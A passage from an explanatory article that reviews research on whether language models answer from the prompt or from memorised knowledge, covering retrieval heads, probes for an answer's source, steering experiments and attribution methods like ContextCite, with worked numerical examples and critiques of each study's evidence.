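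A user's question rarely repeats the wording of the passage that answers it. To find heads that copy in this more realistic case, Wu, Wang and colleagues used the "needle in a haystack" test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asked a question whose answer appeared only in the needle. In one test, the question was what to do in San Francisco, and the needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

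A head copies a token if it puts more attention on that token in the needle than on anything else in the prompt, just as the model writes the same token in its answer. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle that it copies:

score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model and counted a head as a *retrieval head* if its average score exceeded 0.1. Across models from four families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Chat training barely changed which heads did the copying, so an auditor who locates them in a base model can expect to find them in its chat version too. The pattern of scores differs between model families.

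The score shows only that a head attended to the right token, so the team also tested the effect of masking heads. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5 per cent of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the needle's answer, a sandwich in the park. With only some of the retrieval heads masked, the model gave partial answers that mentioned the sandwich but left out the park.

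When Mistral-7B answered ordinary test questions directly, masking its retrieval heads hardly affected its scores, presumably because most of the answers came from memory. The same masking lowered its scores on questions about recent news articles, which it could answer only by reading the articles. So these heads seem to matter for copying and much less for recall. The separation isn't complete, because masking also lowered the model's scores when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. The retrieval score also counts only literal copying, so a head that helps the model paraphrase a passage may score zero.

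### Do the same heads always do the copying?

Wu and colleagues noticed that only the strongest retrieval heads, 12 of them in one version of Llama 2, were active in every test. The weaker ones helped with only some words. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this activity changes from token to token in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Their needle was a random string of characters, so no model could have known it from training.

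In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but that number varied widely. Across all steps, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The researchers compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most often. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.35. When they extended the fixed list to 100 heads, the overlap dropped to 0.12. They concluded that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

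With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list, so an overlap of 0.12 means that nearly all of them were usually on it. For the list of 20, an overlap of 0.35 means that roughly eight or nine of the 13 were on it. The active heads do change from token to token, but in this model they seem to come mostly from the same tenth or so of the heads.

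The masking experiment supports a more modest version of their claim. At each step, Lin and colleagues had the model predict a token, identified the heads that had copied it, masked those heads and had the model predict again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. As they masked up to 20 of the active heads, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 100 per cent to zero, even though other heads from the fixed list became active in their place. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it selects exactly the heads that have just attended to the token the model is about to output. But the result still shows that a short fixed list misses heads that matter for a particular word. Someone who monitored only the usual 20 heads could see little activity and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't copying from the prompt.

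Studies of newer models have therefore confirmed that retrieval heads exist, but cast doubt on the idea that the set is small and constant. Lin and colleagues suggest that inactive retrieval heads could be a sign that a model is hallucinating when it states a fact. But the heads could equally be inactive because the model has remembered the fact correctly.

### When memory and the prompt disagree

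Recall and copying can produce different answers to the same question. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, created such conflicts using capital cities. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" is the recalled answer, and "London" is the answer copied from the prompt. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which produced 62,992 prompts, and ran these on GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI whose training text is public.

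They found that a model was more likely to give the capital it remembered if the country appeared often in the training text. It was less likely to repeat the false capital from the prompt if that city appeared often in the training text, so it would repeat Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. Larger models gave the remembered capital more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

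Yu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. A transformer's final hidden state is the sum of what all its components have added, so they could calculate how much each head contributed directly to the logit of "London" and to that of "Warsaw". The difference between the two contributions shows which answer the head promotes more. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, some consistently promoted the remembered city and others the city in the prompt. The researchers multiplied the output of one strong "memory head" by −0.7, so that it suppressed the answer it had been promoting. Answers from the prompt rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and remembered answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent.

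That is a large effect for one head, but strengthening the head instead of weakening it raised remembered answers only to 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since feed-forward layers hold much of the remembered information. The head also promoted words related to geography, and the intervention failed on CounterFact, a set of prompts about many other kinds of fact, where remembered answers and answers from the context both became rarer and more of the output was invalid. So the head was specific to recalling places, and weakening it would not be a general way to make a model answer from its documents.

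*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. It added the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families to Pythia and GPT-2, and tested five other kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays and who wrote a book.

| Finding of Yu and colleagues | Result of Fouilhé and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Larger models rely more on memory | Held overall, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and remembered answers, but the strength varied between families |
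| Models rely more on memory for countries that appear often in text | Held clearly in 17 of the 31 models. The effect vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B |
| Changing one head can switch the answer | Not tested |

The Qwen3 exceptions have two plausible explanations. The models may have learned even obscure capitals so well that frequency no longer matters, since they trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The frequency estimates may also be wrong, because Qwen3's training text isn't public and the researchers had to use general word counts to estimate how often each country appears in it.

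The replication also shows why a low rate of remembered answers can mislead. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memory to override when they repeated a false author.

The wording of the question mattered more than any property of the models. Rephrasing could shift reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract, and by even more in its full results. In the original question-and-answer form, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. It gave remembered capitals 95 per cent of the time when the same false statement was followed by an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question.

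Other small changes had large effects. Repeating the false statement once made Pythia models of every size choose it in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the context from 29 to 93 per cent, but the same irrelevant text lowered it in some other models. Only a coherent passage that elaborated on the false statement made all 31 models rely more on the context.

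Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect either. Averaged over all kinds of fact, it lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the standard assistant versions of Ministral-3. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the special formatting that assistants normally receive, and mostly limited answers to ten tokens, so the exact percentages may not apply to a chatbot in normal use. But they do show that results from a single form of question are not enough to describe a model as one that "trusts its memory".

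### Two signals in one answer

The conflict experiments also suggest that an answer may not have a single source. In Pythia-1.4B, Yu and colleagues found heads that promoted "Warsaw" and heads that promoted "London" for the same prompt. The heads that favoured the losing answer were still contributing, even though that answer did not appear in the output. *Competition of Mechanisms*, by Ortu, Jin and colleagues, likewise treats recall and copying as processes in the same model that compete until one dominates the final prediction.

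Recall alone may combine several mechanisms. *Summing Up the Facts* reports four independent mechanisms that models use to complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Their contributions add up to favour the correct answer, though any one of them may be too weak to produce it.

In a hypothetical example, memory adds 6 to the logit of "boxer" and the false biography of Mike Tyson adds 5 to the logit of "firefighter". The model answers "boxer", which is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as "firefighter". Labeling the source of this answer "memory" would be correct, but it would leave out the biography's strong influence. A slight change could have changed the answer. If a new wording of the question halved the contribution from memory, "firefighter" would lead by 5 to 3. If the biography instead correctly called Tyson a boxer, both contributions would go to "boxer", for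 a total of 11, and removing either one would leave the answer unchanged.

"Which source did the answer come from?" can mean "which source's removal would change the answer?" or "how much did each source contribute?" In the example where the sources conflict, the answer to both questions is memory. When the sources agree, removing one at a time suggests that neither mattered, although both contributed. Naming a single source works well enough when one signal is much stronger than the other. Otherwise, measuring each contribution would be more informative, but the result would depend on the method, because later layers build on what earlier ones added and the contributions are harder to separate than in the example.

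The evidence about individual heads is also less certain than the general picture. Yu and colleagues examined heads only in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, which found that a slight change in the degree of conflict can turn a "memory head" into a "context head", or the reverse. If so, giving each head a fixed label would be unreliable, even if the model always contained both signals.

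In newer models, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the two answers from layer to layer. In every model family, a decisive gap opened only in the second half of the network. Meng and colleagues had also found that GPT-2's answer forms at the last token in late layers, so this finding appears to hold in newer models. The gap shows which answer is ahead, but not how much the losing source contributed, because two strong signals could produce the same gap as two weak ones.

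## Can internal signals show whether the model used the prompt or its memory?

When a prompt contradicts what a model remembers, the answer shows which source the model used, so researchers can use such answers to train a probe. If the probe learned something general about sources, an auditor could use it on answers whose source isn't clear from the text.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, tried this on four open models with up to 8 billion weights. They first asked each model for a fact, such as Elvis Presley's citizenship, and recorded its answer, right or wrong. They then put a false statement before the question, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", choosing replacement answers to which the model gave a very low probability. If the model now answered "Japan", they labelled the answer "context". If it repeated its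 original answer, they labelled it "memory", and they discarded all other answers. They also divided the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The best probe read the 15th layer of Pythia-1.4B at the words that express the relation ("is a citizen of") and scored 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained probes on the first token of the prompt. A transformer processes that token without access to later ones, so it can't carry information about the false statement, and these probes scored about 50 per cent. But the other probes could have beaten chance just by detecting how familiar the subject was, because the models relied more on memory for subjects that appeared often in training text, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with capitals. The control doesn't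 rule this out, since the first token of a name carries little information about familiarity. "Lisa", for example, could begin many names besides that of Lisa Appignanesi, one of the people in the data. Tighidet and colleagues call their finding a correlation. They also didn't test passages that agree with the model's memory or are unrelated to it.

### Finding the heads that read the prompt

Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for a signal in the attention heads of three models, the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They first had to work out how much each head contributes to an answer. Attention weights are an unreliable measure of this, because a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer, and some heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Ablation is more reliable but needs at least one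 run per head.

The researchers chose *relevance propagation*, which starts from the answer's logit and works backwards, dividing it among the values that produced it. Suppose a unit computes 2a + 3b, with a = 1 and b = 2. Its output is 8, so the method credits a with 2 and b with 6. It then divides a's credit among the values that produced a, and so on back to the prompt. AttnLRP, a version of the method for transformers, adds rules for the steps that aren't simple sums, and it scores every head in one backward pass. A negative score means that a component contributed negatively to the answer's logit. The researchers kept only the positive scores, which separated the heads more clearly.

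The relevance of head h to an answer y is

Rₕ(y) = Σᵢ Σₖ r⁺(zᵢₖ)

where zᵢₖ is the k-th number in the head's output at token i, and r⁺ is that number's relevance to y, or zero if the relevance is negative. The researchers compared this total between open-book runs, in which the passage contained a false answer, and closed-book runs, in which the model answered correctly from memory. The score for each head is

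Dₕ = average open-book Rₕ(false answer) − average closed-book Rₕ(correct answer)

The 100 heads with the highest scores were called *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest were called *parametric heads*. Each group is about a tenth of all the heads in Llama. The questions came from NQ-Swap, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages in which a false answer replaces the correct one.

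Ablation confirmed that these heads matter. The researchers measured recall, the share of the expected answer that appears in the model's reply. In Llama, removing 20 in-context heads in open-book tests, or 20 parametric heads in closed-book tests, cut recall by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the test. Removing all 100 cut it by 44 to 69 per cent, while removing random heads barely affected it. The same heads also mattered on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that was not used to choose them. Removing 20 in-context heads hurt performance about as much as removing 100 of the retrieval heads identified by Wu and colleagues' attention-based score.

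The two kinds of head were not fully separate. Removing the parametric heads had little effect on open-book answers and slightly improved the model's use of false passages, as one would expect if memory had been competing with the passages. But removing the in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, which had no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to some in-context heads processing the question. They therefore traced each head's relevance to particular words in the prompt and distinguished *task heads*, which draw on the question, from retrieval heads, which draw on the answer in the passage.

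They tested each kind by intervening on it, using short biographies of about 4,000 notable people:

- **Task heads.** The researchers saved these heads' outputs after a question such as "In which place was he born?" and inserted them while the model read another person's biography with no question attached. Llama answered the missing question, with a recall of 95 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when they used random heads.
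- **Parametric heads.** They saved these heads' outputs at the end of "John Steinbeck worked as" and inserted them while Mistral answered a question about where Paul McCartney was born. Mistral answered "Salinas, California", which is Steinbeck's birthplace. The transfer often failed, though, with a recall of 44 per cent in Mistral and 35 per cent in Gemma, compared with 13 and 7 per cent for random heads.
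- **Retrieval heads.** They hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced these heads to attend to it. Llama then wrote out the title, with a recall of 93 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for random heads.

The Steinbeck result is striking because the inserted outputs carried his birthplace even though the saved statement was about his occupation. The finding about task heads matters more for tracing an answer's source. Many in-context heads may only be reading the question, so high activity across the whole group doesn't show that the model is using a document. The retrieval heads are better to monitor for that.

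### A probe that watches for copying

Kahardipraja and colleagues built their probe on the strongest retrieval heads, 40 in Llama and Mistral and 30 in Gemma. For a candidate answer token t, the probe first works out how strongly each head pushes the model towards t:

ℓₕ(t) = LN(Wₕ zₕ) · uₜ

Here zₕ is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, Wₕ is the matrix that turns this output into an addition to the hidden state, LN rescales the result, and uₜ is the list of numbers that the model uses to calculate the logit of t. In effect, this is the logit lens applied to a single head. The probe then adds up the heads' scores:

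s(t) = Σₕ wₕ ℓₕ(t)

The researchers chose the weights wₕ to bring s(t) as close as possible to 1 for tokens from the context and to 0 for tokens from memory. They used separate examples to set the cut-off between the two labels.

In their demonstration, they asked "Where does llama originate from?" and supplied a document that mentions Meta, the company that makes the Llama models. The probe labelled "Meta" as context, and "South America" and "Africa" as memory. To see how it could do this, suppose there are only two heads, with invented weights of 0.3 and 0.2. If their invented scores for "Meta" are 2 and 1.5, then s = 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. If their scores for "South America" are 0.2 and 0.1, then s = 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.5, also invented, the probe labels "Meta" as context and "South America" as memory. Llamas don't come from Africa, so the label for "Africa" illustrates that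 the probe detects where a candidate answer came from, not whether it is true.

The same weights can locate the source in the document. Each token j gets the score

Âⱼ = Σₕ wₕ ℓₕ(t) Aₕⱼ

where Aₕⱼ is the attention that head h pays to token j from the end of the prompt. If the two heads put 0.7 and 0.6 of their attention on "Meta" in the document, that token scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.60. If they put 0.1 and 0.2 on the word "language", it scores 0.12. The method picks the token with the highest score.

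| Model | AUC for context or memory | Position found from attention | Position found by relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 84% | 96% |

Relevance propagation locates the source more accurately than the attention probe, but it needs an extra backward pass. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses attention values that are already available once the model has read the prompt. The position test covered only false answers that appeared in the passage, so every case had a correct location to find.

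The AUC is more convincing than the earlier 87 per cent because the researchers kept only prompts for which the passage's false answer and the remembered correct answer were both among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They could then compare the heads' scores for the two answers on identical inputs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains why this kind of comparison helps with a different probe, one that predicts whether an answer will be correct. Across many questions, such a probe can succeed by detecting which questions are hard, but it can't do so when it compares two answers to the same question. Similarly, the retrieval-head probe can't succeed just by detecting familiar subjects.

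An auditor needs the probe when the answer is in the passage but the model may have remembered it anyway, and the experiment contains few if any such cases. The false answer is always in the passage, and the correct answer normally isn't, because NQ-Swap's creators removed it. Searching the passage for each answer should therefore separate the two almost perfectly, without access to the model's internals. The experiment also tests only the first token of each answer. Lin and colleagues found that the heads doing the copying change from token to token, so a fixed list of 40 heads could work less well on the rest of a long answer.

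### Forcing the model to use one source

Boer and colleagues object to training probes on conflicts, because a conflict mixes up where an answer came from with how the model settles a disagreement. They built a data set, AttriWiki, in which only one source should be able to supply each answer. They made it in five steps:

1. From a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia pages, a program picks out names of people, places and other things. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, selects up to three from each passage.
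2. The researchers test whether the target model knows each name, using three prompts that leave it out. One is the passage itself, cut off just before the name. Another is a question. The last is a dialogue in which Alice has forgotten the name and Bob is about to supply it. If the model gets any of them right, they count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to supply it from memory. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o-mini removes a different one, so that both kinds of passage have gone through similar editing.
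4. GPT-4o-mini adds the beginning of a sentence that calls for the name, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named".
5. The target model completes the sentence, and the researchers save its hidden states at the first token of the reply and at the last token of the name.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The "context" labels are sound, since the model had failed three times to produce the name without seeing it. The "memory" labels in AttriWiki are looser, because they mean only that the name wasn't in the prompt. In GPT-4o-mini's instructions, the sample passage is about Winston Churchill and the name to remove is "United Kingdom". The edited passage still describes him as a prime minister born in Oxfordshire, so a model could infer the country from that.

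The simplest probe, which reads only the final layer, scored a macro-F1 of about 0.84 at the first token of the reply. A better one reads a blend of all the layers:

h̄ = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ

p = σ(w·h̄ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and p is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. The shares α_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. Training fits them together with w and b, so it also identifies which layers are most useful to the probe. At the first token, layer 16 of 32 had the largest share in Llama, while somewhat later layers had the largest share in the other two models.

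On articles not used in training, the blended probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the reply and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network raised the best score only slightly, to just over 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored at most 0.68, so the hidden states add a lot of information.

The probe also seemed to work on two other datasets without retraining. SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs that contain the answers. The researchers removed the questions that the model could answer without the paragraph, so the right label was always "context", and the probe was correct for 94.3 to 99.7 per cent of the rest. WebQuestions has no passages, so the right label was always "memory", and the probe was correct for 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because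 a program that outputs "context" whenever the prompt includes a passage, and "memory" otherwise, would score 100 per cent on both datasets.

### What is the AttriWiki probe detecting?

The two kinds of example in AttriWiki differ in more than their source. The model knows the names in the memory examples but not those in the context examples, and only the context examples include the name in the prompt. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the name is familiar or whether the model is repeating something from the prompt. Repetition should be especially easy to detect at the last token of the name, where the probe scores best, because by then the model has repeated the whole name.

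Boer and colleagues made three variants of SQuAD to test for shortcuts. The table compares their results with the labels that two imaginary detectors would give, one responding only to familiarity and the other only to repetition.

| Test | Does the model know the fact? | Is the answer in the passage? | Familiarity detector | Repetition detector | Boer and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
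| Ordinary SQuAD | No | Yes | Context | Context | Context, 94.3 to 99.7% |
| Unrelated passage | Yes | No | Memory | Memory | Memory, 92% |
| Relevant passage, known fact | Yes | Yes | Memory | Context | Context, 87.1% |
| Unrelated passage containing the answer | Yes | Yes | Memory | Context | Memory, 72.4% (Llama only) |

The test with unrelated passages shows that the probe isn't just detecting that a passage is present. It doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting familiarity or repetition, because a detector of either one would also pass the test.

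The test with relevant passages and known facts is evidence against familiarity as the explanation. If the probe responded only to whether the model knew the fact, it would have labelled these answers as memory, but it labelled 87.1 per cent of them as context. Nobody knows which source the model actually used for these answers, so the probe's labels don't establish Boer and colleagues' conclusion that models overwhelmingly rely on the context when either source could supply the answer. A probe that detected only repetition would have labelled all of these answers as context.

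Only the last test checks whether the probes merely detect repetition. The researchers put the correct answer word for word into a passage that had nothing to do with the question. If memory is counted as the right label for every answer, the linear probe was correct for 72.4 per cent of them and the small neural network for 54.1 per cent. A pure repetition detector would have been wrong every time, so the linear probe must be using something else as well. But it gave the memory label for 92 per cent of answers when the passage did not contain the answer, so including the answer seems to affect its output considerably.

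Even the 72.4 per cent is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the supposedly unrelated passages at random and didn't check that they were irrelevant, so the model may sometimes have picked up the answer from them. In those cases "context" would have been the correct label. Some of the apparent errors may therefore not be errors, and the experiment can't show how many.

The probe could also be detecting whether the passage answers the question. Such a detector would give the majority label in every row of the table, but it would fail when the model ignores a passage that answers the question. Conflict prompts can supply these cases. Boer and colleagues object to training on such prompts, but testing a probe trained on AttriWiki on them would still be useful, and the researchers didn't do this.

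*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes a weaker claim for a related method, which compares a model's hidden states for the same question with and without a passage and uses the differences to detect whether the passage was in the model's training data. A model trained on the passage could have answered from memory, but may not have done so. The paper therefore calls its signal a diagnostic and "not a per-generation source verifier".

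### Does using the wrong source cause errors?

Boer and colleagues also compared the probe's labels with whether the answers were correct, in two situations where the model could rely on only one source. In the first, the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, so it needed its memory. In the second, the model didn't know the fact but the passage contained it, so it needed the context. Errors were more common when the probe's label didn't match the source the model needed, rising by up to about 70 per cent when the model needed its memory but the probe indicated context, and by about 30 per cent in the reverse case. This association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

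Here too the "source" is only the label the probe assigned, and the size of the increase gives some reason to doubt those labels. An answer that really came from an irrelevant passage would almost always be wrong. The researchers measured the effect as a relative risk, so a 70 per cent increase presumably means that the error rate was 1.7 times as high. If nearly all the answers labelled "context" were wrong, then about 59 per cent of those labelled "memory" must have been wrong too, even though the model had shown that it knew these facts. More likely, some of the "context" labels were mistaken.

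If a mismatch between the probe's label and the required source predicts errors, a developer can still have the system recheck those answers, whatever the probe is detecting. But the association is weak evidence that the wrong source caused the errors, because a model that is about to give a wrong answer may have unusual hidden states for other reasons, and a probe could easily mislabel those. Boer and colleagues add that every model needs its own probe, and often a new one after retraining, and that their method works less well on answers without a clear name.

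### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that tracked the source perfectly might be detecting a by-product, so researchers would still have to change the signal to show that the model uses it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, did this for how authoritative a claim sounds, which strongly affects the choice of source. They told Qwen2.5-7B either "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple", and then asked what colour grass is. The model followed the false claim about 90 per cent of the time when it sounded authoritative and 14 per cent of the time when it was presented as a rumour.

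The researchers first measured how the hidden states for authoritative claims differed from those for rumours. Using prompts in which the claim was true, so that there was no conflict, they subtracted the average hidden state for rumours from the average for authoritative claims. The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. When they added 4d to the hidden states for rumours like the purple-grass one, the model followed the rumours 76 per cent of the time. When they subtracted 3d from the hidden states for authoritative claims, the model followed those claims only 6 per cent of the time.

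This technique, *steering*, proves that the direction can change the answer. It doesn't prove that the model normally uses it, because 4d is four times the natural difference and may push the hidden state well outside its usual range. So Shih and colleagues also swapped natural values between prompts. If s is d scaled to length 1, then z = s·h measures how far a hidden state h extends in that direction. To give a rumour the value that belongs to the authoritative version of the same claim, they used

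h′ = h_rumour + (z_authority − z_rumour) s

The swap changes only one coordinate of the hidden state. The researchers made it at eight layers, and also in the opposite direction, giving authoritative claims the values of rumours.

They measured the result as *gap closure*. Let p_A and p_R be the shares of authoritative claims and rumours that the model follows, and let p_A′ and p_R′ be the same shares after the swaps. Then

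gap closure = [(p_R′ − p_R) + (p_A − p_A′)] / (p_A − p_R)

Gap closure was 68 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. The paper's abstract describes this as reproducing 30 to 68 per cent of the effect of authority, which is an overstatement because the formula adds the results of two swaps, so a complete effect would score 200 per cent. For example, if the shares were 0.9 and 0.1 and the swaps exactly reversed them, the formula would give (0.8 + 0.8) / 0.8 = 2. The average swap therefore reproduced about 34 per cent of the effect in Qwen, 28 per cent in Llama and 15 per cent in OLMo. The models seem to use the direction, but most of the effect of authority must arise in other ways.

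Swapping more directions at once had a larger effect. On new colour facts in Qwen, the average swap reproduced 33 per cent of the effect with one direction, 69 per cent with two and 84 per cent with four. But when the researchers shuffled the labels "authoritative" and "rumour" before choosing the directions, the resulting pairs worked at least as well as the original pair in all 99 trials, and the resulting sets of four matched or beat the original set in 66 of 99. The extra directions evidently affect the answer, but not because they represent authority. Without this kind of control, researchers can misinterpret a signal even when the intervention succeeds.

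The direction also worked much less well on other questions. Shih and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about what objects are made of. On these, directions learned from the colour questions closed 8.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 57.4 per cent for directions learned from the materials questions. On the colour questions, the materials directions closed 21.4 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for the colour directions. (This run was separate from the one that gave 68 per cent.) The values themselves, however, transferred well. Inserting values from colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68.4 per cent of the gap. The model may represent authority on a similar scale in both tasks but along different directions, although the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways.

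The contrast between reading a signal and showing that the model uses it was sharpest for questions about countries and American states. A direction learned on one set distinguished authoritative claims from rumours on the other with an AUC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping values along that direction changed how often the model followed the claim by at most 1.4 percentage points for countries and 3.8 for states, while the claim's authority made a difference of 45 and 49 points. The researchers swapped values at only one layer at a time in this test. Repeated swaps might have had more effect, as they did on the colour questions. Still, reading the signal almost perfectly on new questions did not guarantee that changing it would change the answer.

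Shih and colleagues studied how authoritative a claim sounds, not which source an answer came from, so their results don't show whether models use the signal that the AttriWiki probe detects. But they make the probe's high scores on new data (SQuAD and WebQuestions) weaker evidence that models use it, because the authority directions passed a comparable test on countries and states and still hardly affected the answers. A direct test would take pairs of similar conflict prompts, one where the model follows the passage and one where it follows its memory, and swap the values along the probe's direction. If the model used the signal, its answers should tend to switch.

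An auditor who only wants to label answers by source may not need a signal that influences which source the model uses. A by-product would work as well, provided it always accompanied the source. But because the model's behaviour would not depend on the by-product, further training could weaken or alter it while the answers stayed the same, and the auditor would have no warning that the probe had stopped working. A developer who wants to make a model rely on its documents by changing its hidden states does need a signal that influences the source, because changing a by-product would not change which source the model uses.

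On this point, the evidence is better for the retrieval-head probe, which measures what particular heads contribute to an answer. Kahardipraja and colleagues showed that forcing those heads to attend to a phrase makes the model write it. They have not shown that the probe's label for an individual answer predicts what happens when those heads are switched off. Their ablations measured only how often the expected answer disappeared, and the model might have replaced it with the remembered answer, another answer or nonsense. To test the label, they could take prompts in which the model gives the passage's false answer, switch off the heads that contributed most to the "context" label, and check whether the model gives the remembered answer instead.

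## What can be shown when the prompt and the memory hold the same fact?

Suppose a user writes "Paris is the capital of France" in a prompt and then asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris", but any current model also learned this fact in training. An auditor wants to know whether the answer came from the prompt or from training.

The auditor deletes the sentence and asks again, and the model still answers "Paris". This shows that the model can answer from memory alone, but it may still have used the sentence the first time.

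Some of the difficulty comes from measuring the passage's effect as a change in probability. Say that memory adds 6 to the logit of "Paris", the passage adds 5, and the only serious rival has a logit of 0. The probability of "Paris" is 0.99998 with the passage and 0.998 without it. Deleting the passage lowers the probability by only a quarter of a percentage point, because memory alone already brings it close to its maximum of 1. The *log odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), have no maximum, and they fall from 11 to 6, a drop equal to the passage's contribution. This works only if the two contributions add up. If the model recalls a fact less strongly when it can read the fact in the prompt, the log odds might be 6 both with and without the passage, and deleting it would change neither measure.

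The auditor could instead change "Paris" to "Lyon" in the passage. If the model then answers "Lyon", the passage can override its memory. Such a model might always copy the answer from the passage, or it might recall the answer, compare it with the passage and use the passage's answer only when the two differ. Both kinds of model would answer "Paris" to the original prompt and "Lyon" to the altered one, but only the first kind took "Paris" from the passage. If the model still answers "Paris", the source is also unclear, because the passage may have reinforced that answer even if it was too weak to change it.

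The Lyon test does show what the model will do if the document changes, which is often what an operator needs to know. An airline about to change its refund policy can put the new page in its chatbot's context and see whether the chatbot follows it. The airline should use the chatbot's normal prompt, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question can reverse the result.

### Support is easier to measure than use

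Most experiments avoid this problem by making the prompt contradict the model's memory. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) studied agreement directly in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They split 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each state one fact, gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences about a topic, and asked the models to describe the topic. With 30 or more sentences in the prompt, about 67 per cent of the statements in the responses counted as contextual and 33 per cent as parametric.

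A statement counted as contextual if the prompt entailed it. In one example, GPT-4o was given a few facts about the Boeing 717. It repeated that the aircraft has two engines, which counted as contextual, and added that it can carry up to 117 passengers, which counted as parametric. But the researchers had chosen Wikipedia because models have already learned much of its content, so GPT-4o could have drawn the number of engines from memory too. The 67 per cent therefore measures corroborative attribution, and the share that the models took from the prompt could be lower. The 33 per cent is better evidence of memory, since a model can't simply copy a statement that isn't in the prompt, although some of these statements were probably inferences or inventions.

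Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to present facts in the same order as the prompt. This may be because the model was reading the facts from the prompt, but the researchers point out that it may also be the natural order for describing a topic, which the model could produce from memory. Shuffling the sentences in the prompt would separate the two explanations.

### Deleting passages at random

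Deleting one passage at a time also fails when several passages repeat a fact. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, deletes many at once:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences, and record the model's original answer.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on this subset, calculate the probability f that it would give the original answer, and convert it to log odds, g = log(f/(1 − f)).
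4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new subsets, 32 times in the cheapest version that the researchers tested.
5. Find the scores w₁, w₂ and so on that best predict the results from the formula

ĝ = b + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The score wⱼ estimates how much sentence j raises the log odds of the answer.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences. An ordinary linear fit can't determine 98 scores from 32 results. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a fitting method that minimises

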